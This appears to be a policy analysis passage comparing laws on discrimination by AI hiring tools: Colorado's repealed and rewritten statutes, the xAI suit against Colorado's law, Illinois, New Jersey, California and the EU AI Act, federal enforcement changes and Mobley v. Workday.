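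Scholars disagree about what *Ricci* means for software. According to *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (2019), some fairness researchers concluded that the decision might prohibit correcting an algorithm after the fact. Some legal scholars read it more narrowly because the firefighters had spent time and money preparing for the exam, which few people do for a résumé screener.

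The timing of a change to a hiring tool may be the safest guide to whether the change is legal. In Ricci v. DeStefano, the Supreme Court said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to people of every race. *Don't Let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back* (2022) argues that designing and vetting a screening system in advance should therefore be legal. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* would also allow changes after an audit if they affect only future applicants. On that reading, an employer that finds an impact ratio of 0.6 in last year's records may change the tool for next year but should not rescore last year's applicants.

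Developers can often improve a ratio without treating any group differently. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) points out that many different models can predict an outcome equally well, so a less discriminatory one almost always exists. Suppose two résumé screeners predict job performance equally well, but the ratio for Black applicants is 0.72 with one and 0.86 with the other. Both apply a single rule to everyone, and the employer can choose the second.

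A developer can train and compare many models before selling one, but an employer cannot try out hundreds of versions of a manager. This difference matters in court because a less discriminatory alternative can decide a disparate impact case. Local Law 144 does not require a search for alternatives, so an audit does not show whether an equally accurate tool would have had a better impact ratio.

The search has limits. Two models may predict supervisors' ratings equally well, but the ratings themselves may be biased. The pymetrics results suggest that a model adjusted before release can still produce gaps among real applicants. The developer must also look at race to choose a model for its ratios, and opponents could challenge that after *Ricci* and the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that in some cases the best correction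 would let the program itself use race, for example to detect that teachers write weaker letters for equally able Black students, but the 1991 ban makes that very risky in hiring.

### Which lessons carry over

Managers' resistance to training has only a weak parallel in hiring software, because software can't resist. But recruiters can use its scores selectively, as managers did with job tests. However, Wilson and colleagues' experiment suggests that the greater danger may be recruiters who follow a biased score too closely.

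The lesson about weak sanctions applies strongly to hiring software too. Software is often cheap to correct, so vendors may need less pressure to act. The manufacturer of the health program seems to have needed little more than proof of the problem. But the researchers first had to get the patients' records, and a hiring vendor has little reason to give anyone similar access if neither it nor its customers expect consequences from a bad ratio.

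Narrow audits are probably a bigger problem for hiring software than they were for managers. To be as broad as the contractor reviews of the 1970s, a review of hiring software would have to cover the training examples, the employer's prompt, the cutoff for each job and how recruiters use the scores. An audit that reports pooled ratios for the tool can miss problems in any of these.

The need for a responsible person also applies strongly to hiring software. A diversity manager could ask a department head why he had passed over a woman, because both answered to the same chief executive. With software, the engineer who could retrain the model usually doesn't work for the employer that has to publish the ratio, and Local Law 144 does not make anyone at either company answer for the result.

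Firms that had a compliance review in the 1970s kept their gains for about twenty years, perhaps because their hiring routines stayed in place. Gains from auditing hiring software may not last as long because software changes much faster, and a yearly bias audit may describe a model that the vendor has already replaced. Among the OpenAI models that Gao and colleagues tested, the racial gap was 2.12 points in favor of white names in 2023 and 0.61 points in favor of Black names in 2024, with no significant gap in 2026.

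## How current algorithmic discrimination laws are designed

A vendor can retrain a hiring tool in weeks but needs an incentive to do so, and lawmakers have tried several ways to create one. The table compares their laws with the old contractor program on the features that mattered most in the earlier evidence.

| Law | Who checks the tools or practices | Does a bad result create a duty? | Does a regulator look without a complaint? | Who in the firm answers for results? | Are results in one public place? | Can individuals sue? |
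|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor program, until 2025 | An inspector whom the agency assigned | Yes, a negotiated fix | Yes | A named official | No | No |
| New York City, 2023 | An auditor whom the employer or vendor picks and pays | No | Rarely | Nobody | No | Only under other laws |
| Colorado, 2024 (repealed) | The employer, or someone it hired | Yes, a report to the attorney general | The attorney general could demand the assessments | Staff listed in a risk program | No | Only under other laws |
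| Colorado, from 2027 | Nobody | No | Possible, with little money for it | A reviewer, for single appeals | No | Only under other laws |
| Illinois, 2026 | Nobody | Liability, if someone proves it | Seldom | Nobody | No | Yes |
| New Jersey, 2025 | Nobody | Liability, if someone proves it | Seldom | Nobody | No | Yes |
| California employment rules, 2025 | Nobody, but testing counts as evidence | The employer's response counts as evidence | Seldom | Nobody | No | Yes |
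| European Union, from December 2027 | Usually the vendor itself | Yes, the vendor must correct the tool | National authorities can | Trained overseers at the employer, managers at the vendor | A register lists tools, not bias results | Mainly under other laws |

American laws take two approaches that would work better together. New York City's law and Colorado's first law required firms to examine their tools but gave applicants no new right to sue. Applicants can sue under the laws of Illinois, New Jersey and California, but those laws don't require anyone to calculate the selection rates that would help applicants win.

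### Colorado's first law

In May 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a broad law against discrimination by AI. Senate Bill 24-205 covered "high-risk" systems, including those that influence who gets a job. The Colorado General Assembly (2024) required both vendors and employers that used the systems to take "reasonable care" to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The law defined algorithmic discrimination to include unlawful disparate impact as well as different treatment.

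Employers also had to set up a risk management program that specified the staff responsible. They had to complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of a modification, according to the trade publication HR Dive. An employer that discovered its tool had discriminated had 90 days to tell the attorney general, according to a presentation published by the New Mexico Legislature. The attorney general could ask to see the impact assessments.

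Colorado's law was the closest any American AI law has come to the contractor program. Firms would have assessed themselves every year, put specific people in charge, and known that an official might read the file. But the law created no inspectors and no schedule of reviews. Contractors in the 1980s kept writing yearly plans after enforcement weakened, and the program's gains disappeared. Colorado's assessments would probably have failed in the same way unless the attorney general had regularly requested them and acted on their contents.

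Colorado's law never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it while voicing concern that it could hamper the state's AI industry (HR Dive, 2026). Lawmakers failed to agree on changes in the 2025 regular session and again in a special session that August, so they moved the start date from February to June 2026. Polis then convened a working group of technology, business, labor and legal leaders (Colorado Sun, 2026). The group's framework became Senate Bill 26-189, which passed in less than two weeks.

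### What Colorado dropped and kept

Colorado's new law repeals the old one and applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. It drops the duty of care and the requirements for risk management programs, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general, according to the privacy group EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, said that "everybody lost and everybody won", according to Axios' *Colorado lawmakers send new AI bill to the governor* (2026).

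What remains is mostly a set of rights for people whom a tool has helped to reject. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), an employer must:

- give notice before it uses a tool that will "materially influence" a decision, which a prominent public posting can satisfy
- within 30 days of rejecting someone, describe the decision and the tool's part in it in plain language
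- tell the person how to find out the tool's name, version and developer and what personal data it used
- let the person correct wrong data and, where "commercially reasonable", ask for a human to review the decision
- keep records for three years.

Colorado's rewritten AI law requires vendors to give employers a description of the training data, the tool's known limitations and instructions for monitoring it. It does not require anyone to calculate a selection rate. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes the change as a shift from governance obligations toward disclosure, explanation, correction and human review.

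Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce these duties. He must first give a firm 60 days to fix a violation if he thinks a fix is possible, unless the firm broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. For example, an employer that rejected 2,000 applicants without sending any notices because its managers misread the law could avoid a penalty by starting to send them within 60 days of the attorney general's warning. The requirement to offer this grace period ends in 2030. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need two-fifths of one extra employee. From 2028, the attorney general must report every January how many cases he brought and how many grace periods he offered.

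The law has stronger rules on who pays when a tool discriminates. In a suit under the state's existing discrimination laws, a court must divide fault between the vendor and the employer. If the court awards $1 million and finds the vendor 60 percent at fault, the vendor's share is $600,000, and a contract clause that makes the employer cover it is void. This gives vendors a reason to fix their tools that New York's law does not. Complying with the notice rules is not a defense in such a suit.

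### The attorney general's rules

The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, would require an employer's notice to a rejected applicant to include the principal reasons for the decision, the applicant's score if it was one of them, and any inference behind the decision. Citing the employer's "internal standards" would not be enough. In one example, an employer tells an applicant that it inferred her socioeconomic status from her job history and address. In another, an employer tells a rejected candidate that the software's score counted equally with his interviewers' scores.

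The draft also sets standards for human review. Where feasible, the reviewer must not be the person who made the original decision or anyone who works under that person. Managers may not steer the reviewer, and the reviewer may not use automated tools. The employer must answer within 45 days with reasons specific to the evidence, and keep a record of who reviewed the case and why that person upheld or reversed the decision.

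In New York, an applicant often can't know that software scored her. Colorado's notices should reduce that problem. But a notice gives a rejected applicant information only about herself, so a woman could learn that she scored 61 without learning that the tool passes men at twice the rate of women. The draft would allow, but not require, an employer to publish how often the tool produced each result, and it does not mention results by race or sex.

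Colorado's appeal to a human reviewer resembles the grievance procedures that US firms adopted decades ago. Nearly every disadvantaged group lost ground after firms introduced them, perhaps because managers resented being challenged. Colorado's reviews correct only one decision at a time, but they may not do the same harm, since recruiters may mind less when someone reverses a program's decision than when someone reverses their own.

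Colorado's law will therefore probably give rejected applicants better information and fix some errors, such as a license missing from an applicant's file or a criminal record that belongs to someone else. It is unlikely to change the mix of groups that get hired, unless the notices lead enough applicants to sue under other laws.

### Which tools Colorado will cover

Much depends on how a law defines a covered tool. In New York, employers could decide that a recruiter's involvement took them outside the law. Colorado's statute covers a tool if its output is more than a "de minimis" factor in a decision and affects the outcome. In August the Colorado Department of Law asked the public, in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), to choose between two readings of this definition.

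Under the broader reading, a factor is de minimis only if its effect is trifling, regardless of whether other factors counted for more. Under the narrower one, a factor can be de minimis if independent factors "played a significantly larger role". Under both, a score is presumed to have influenced the decision if the recruiter saw it and the outcome agreed with it. The readings differ most in how an employer can rebut that presumption.

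If a recruiter sees a low score, reads the résumé and rejects the applicant, the broader reading would typically require the employer to show that the recruiter recorded her own judgment before seeing the score, or to offer other strong evidence that her judgment was independent. Under the narrower reading, the employer could show that the recruiter understood the job, had the authority to decide otherwise and reviewed substantial other information that supported the rejection. Most competent recruiters would meet that description. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, the choice between these readings will determine whether the law covers some of the most common recruiting tools.

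The department chose the narrower reading in its interim draft of October 6, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). The Chamber supported that choice but asked the department to stop treating agreement between the tool's output and the outcome as a sign of influence. It argued that the rule "conflates correlation with causation" and that a trained reviewer who agrees with a tool on independent grounds should not count as having followed it.

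The Chamber is right that agreement does not prove influence. But only the employer has the evidence to show whether there was influence, so it makes sense to ask for it. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment had every résumé and full authority to choose, yet they usually followed a heavily biased AI. On paper, they would meet much of the narrower test for independence. Even so, Colorado's rule is broader than New York's, because a score can carry less weight than another factor and still bring the employer under the law.

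The attorney general must adopt final rules by January 1, 2027. Phil Weiser, who wrote the drafts, has served the two terms the state allows, so his successor will decide how strictly to enforce the rules.

### The xAI lawsuit

On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block the 2024 law on six constitutional claims, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's page on *xAI v. Weiser*. xAI argued that the law violated free speech by forcing developers to build the state's views on race into their models. It also objected that the law's definition of discrimination exempted tools used to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

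The US government joined the case on xAI's side two weeks later. It argued that a firm required to monitor its results for disparities will adjust its software until they disappear, so that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". The Justice Department said this would make developers themselves discriminate by race and sex, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026).

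The objection that numerical targets act as quotas is familiar from hiring goals, but it is more serious for software. Contractors nearly always missed their hiring goals, so those goals did not work as quotas, whereas a developer can hit a target ratio exactly. However, a developer can often do so without treating any group differently, by choosing an equally accurate model with a smaller gap between groups.

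The court may never decide the question. On April 27 a magistrate judge approved a joint request to pause the case. His order bars the attorney general from enforcing the 2024 law, or any replacement passed in the same session, against violations that happen up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The attorney general may not even investigate those violations. xAI must file its request within 28 days of the final rules, so if the state adopts them on December 20, xAI has until January 17. If the court then rules on March 1, the attorney general cannot pursue violations that happened before March 16.

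The law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes the pause as covering enforcement against xAI, but the order's wording is not limited to one company. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) describes it as a halt to all enforcement. On that broader reading, employers will have duties from January 1 that the state cannot yet enforce. The replacement law removed the duty of care and the definition that xAI challenged, so the company would have to challenge the remaining notice and review requirements instead.

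### Illinois, New Jersey and California

Illinois put its rule into an existing civil rights law, the Illinois Human Rights Act. Since January 1, 2026, the act has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group in hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal, whether or not the employer intended it. Employers may not use zip codes as a proxy for race or another protected trait, and they must tell workers and applicants when they use AI for these decisions. Someone who suspects discrimination can file a charge with the state's Department of Human Rights and then go to court.

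Title VII already prohibits most of what the Illinois law prohibits, so research on discrimination lawsuits is the most useful guide to the law's effects. Each suit typically moved a small number of women and Black men into management, and a first suit often had no effect. The Illinois law will probably have a similarly small effect, concentrated in large companies that lawyers and reporters watch. Its notices should help applicants suspect that a tool discriminated against them, but only if employers give notice. In contrast, Texas's AI law, also in force since January 2026, prohibits only intentional discrimination and states that a disparate impact alone does not prove intent.

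New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights adopted rules in December 2025 that explain how disparate impact works under the state's discrimination law, including for automated hiring tools. As under federal law, a practice that an employer can justify is still illegal if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose. An applicant can therefore challenge a tool because an equally accurate one with a smaller gap between groups exists. New York's audits don't show whether such an alternative exists.

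The New Jersey rules matter more now that federal agencies have stopped bringing such cases, and they give vendors a reason to look for better models before selling them. But the state requires no testing, so an applicant would have to prove the disparity with the employer's records. The rules will probably change little unless the division opens investigations without waiting for complaints.

California has two sets of rules. The employment rules, in force since October 2025, apply the state's discrimination law to automated tools and require employers to keep the related records for four years. They also treat some vendors as the employer's agents. Under these rules, evidence that an employer did or did not test a tool for bias is relevant to a claim or a defense, as are the test's quality, recency, scope and results, and what the employer did about the results.

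The main finding about American judges was that they often accepted an employer's procedures without asking whether they worked, but California courts are instructed to ask. An audit that found a ratio of 0.6 would count against an employer that left the tool unchanged, while an employer that fixed the problem could use the audit in its favor. Of the American laws, California's is the most likely to produce serious testing, mostly by large employers and vendors with lawyers who follow such cases, though outsiders will not see the results unless someone sues.

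California's privacy rules on automated decisions apply from January 1, 2027, the same day as Colorado's law. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two. The California rules cover only businesses above certain sizes, such as about $28 million in yearly revenue, and only tools that replace human decisions. If a recruiter understands a score, reviews it along with other relevant information and can overrule it, the rules don't apply. When they do apply, the business must let people opt out or appeal to a person, but an employer is exempt if the tool only assesses ability to do the job and works "without unlawfully discriminating". An employer could hardly be sure its tool meets that condition without testing it, so the exemption may encourage testing at the few employers that need it.

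### The European Union

The EU's AI Act classes software that filters applications, evaluates candidates or influences promotions as high-risk. The duties for such systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027.

The EU AI Act's duties for hiring tools fall mainly on the vendor, which can retrain the tool. The vendor must examine its training data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination and take steps to reduce them. It must also document the system, log its operation, and correct or withdraw it if it does not meet the requirements. Employers must assign trained people to oversee the tool and tell applicants that it is being used. Fines for most violations can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

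A company can argue that a system on the list poses no significant risk, unless the system profiles people. Scoring an applicant is profiling, so a European employer can't avoid the law the way employers in New York did, by having a recruiter look at the scores.

The EU AI Act's weak point is that vendors of hiring tools normally assess their own compliance, without an outside auditor. In Gujarat, even outside auditors misreported pollution when the plants they audited were paying them, and in France, firms that calculated their own equality scores reported better scores than payroll records implied. The EU will also have a public register of high-risk systems, but it will not show selection rates by race or sex. The act separately requires public bodies to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights, but private employers generally do not have to.

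The EU's law is the strongest of the current ones on paper because national authorities can demand a vendor's documents and data without waiting for a complaint. Its effect will depend on whether 27 countries staff those authorities and let them impose penalties. If they do, vendors will probably remove the gaps they can find before release. Gaps from an employer's cutoff or choice of training examples, like those in the pymetrics data, are more likely to survive.

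### Federal policy since April 2025

US federal policy has moved in the opposite direction from the states. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to deprioritize enforcement of all disparate impact rules. The EEOC then gave its staff until the end of September 2025 to close pending charges based only on disparate impact. In 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion against the EEOC's reading of disparate impact, and the EEOC put forward a plan, still pending, to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines.

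A worker whose charge the EEOC closes can still sue under Title VII, but she loses an investigator who could have demanded the employer's records at no cost to her. That loss matters particularly with hiring software, because a single rejected applicant cannot calculate a selection rate.

The administration has also tried to stop states from filling the gap. An executive order in December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to sue over state AI laws, and a proposed national framework for legislation followed in March 2026, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. The president cannot cancel a state law by order, so he needs a court or Congress to do it. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. Jenner & Block sees the xAI case as a possible first step toward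 achieving in court what failed in Congress.

In July 2026 the Trump administration issued a proposal aimed at what it sees as ideology in state AI laws. It specifically mentioned Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). The government's constitutional argument threatens disparate-impact laws, such as those of Illinois and New Jersey, more than it threatens Colorado's notice requirements. If a court agreed that making firms respond to group disparities is itself discrimination, the same reasoning could apply to those disparate-impact laws.

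### Mobley v. Workday

The most important legal test of hiring software in the United States is a private suit that relies on statutes from the 1960s. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none of them. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

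In *Mobley v. Workday*, Workday argued that it only supplied software and that its customers made the hiring decisions. In July 2024, federal judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday could be the employers' agent. Workday would not be an agent if its software only applied an employer's own criteria, as a spreadsheet might. But Mobley alleged that the software recommended some candidates and rejected others, which employers used to have people do. The EEOC had supported the agency theory in a brief that spring, under the Biden administration.

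In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants over 40 so that they could join his age discrimination claim. Workday had said in court papers that its customers' software rejected about 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue. In June 2026 the court ruled that Workday must face class-action claims on behalf of Black, female and older applicants. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

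The case could let experts who don't work for the vendor examine its records across many employers, which none of the audit laws has done. Research on lawsuits gives reason to expect only modest results from suits against single employers, especially small ones, whose workforces often became less diverse after a loss. A settlement with a vendor could change the tool for every customer, including the 300-person firms that no regulator or reporter watches, but the suit could also end with only a payment and a new contract clause. The EEOC's wins had the most effect where outsiders kept watching, so the most important settlement terms would be continued testing and an independent check on it.

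### The dispute over audit duties

Businesses object to audit duties for three main reasons, the simplest of which is cost. In its comments on Colorado's rules, the Chamber complained that the state had published no estimate of compliance costs and asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations. It also said that requiring employers to name every source of an applicant's data would be infeasible. Banks and technology companies made similar requests at the October hearing, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

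Uncertainty is a better objection than cost. Colorado's employers were to learn which tools the law covers only weeks before it took effect. The department said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw points out that this promise does not bind anyone later. New York's unclear definition caused the same uncertainty.

The most serious objection is that an honest audit creates evidence against the firm that paid for it, which the firm would not have to hand over if it had never calculated its impact ratios. That risk is probably why some New York employers withheld their audits.

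Colorado's 2024 law tried to solve this with two protections. A firm that complied with the law was presumed to have used reasonable care. A firm that found and fixed a violation and followed a recognized risk framework had a defense, as DCI Consulting's *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act* explains. Technology companies fought a 2025 bill that would have removed the protection, according to The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law*. The presumption rewarded completed paperwork, as judges did in equal-opportunity cases when they accepted grievance procedures that protected nobody. The defense was better designed because it rewarded a firm for correcting a problem.

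Groups that want stronger laws reply that without a duty to test, nobody will look for bias. In October, EPIC and two other consumer groups urged Colorado to strengthen its rules. The state's Department of Law had itself asked whether vendors should have to disclose their test results or state that they had done no testing. This would be an inexpensive requirement, but the August draft did not include it. A vendor that had to write "we have not tested this tool for bias" in its sales documents would probably start testing, and an employer that bought the tool anyway would find the purchase hard to defend in California.

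Federal lending law offers a possible compromise. A lender that tests itself for discrimination, for example by sending in matched customers, can keep the results out of court if it corrects what it finds. The protection does not cover calculations from the lender's existing loan files, so copying the rule into hiring law would not protect an impact ratio. A hiring law could instead send the results to a regulator and keep them out of court unless the firm fails to fix a problem within a set time. This would remove employers' strongest reason not to test, but the regulator would have to check that the fixes worked.
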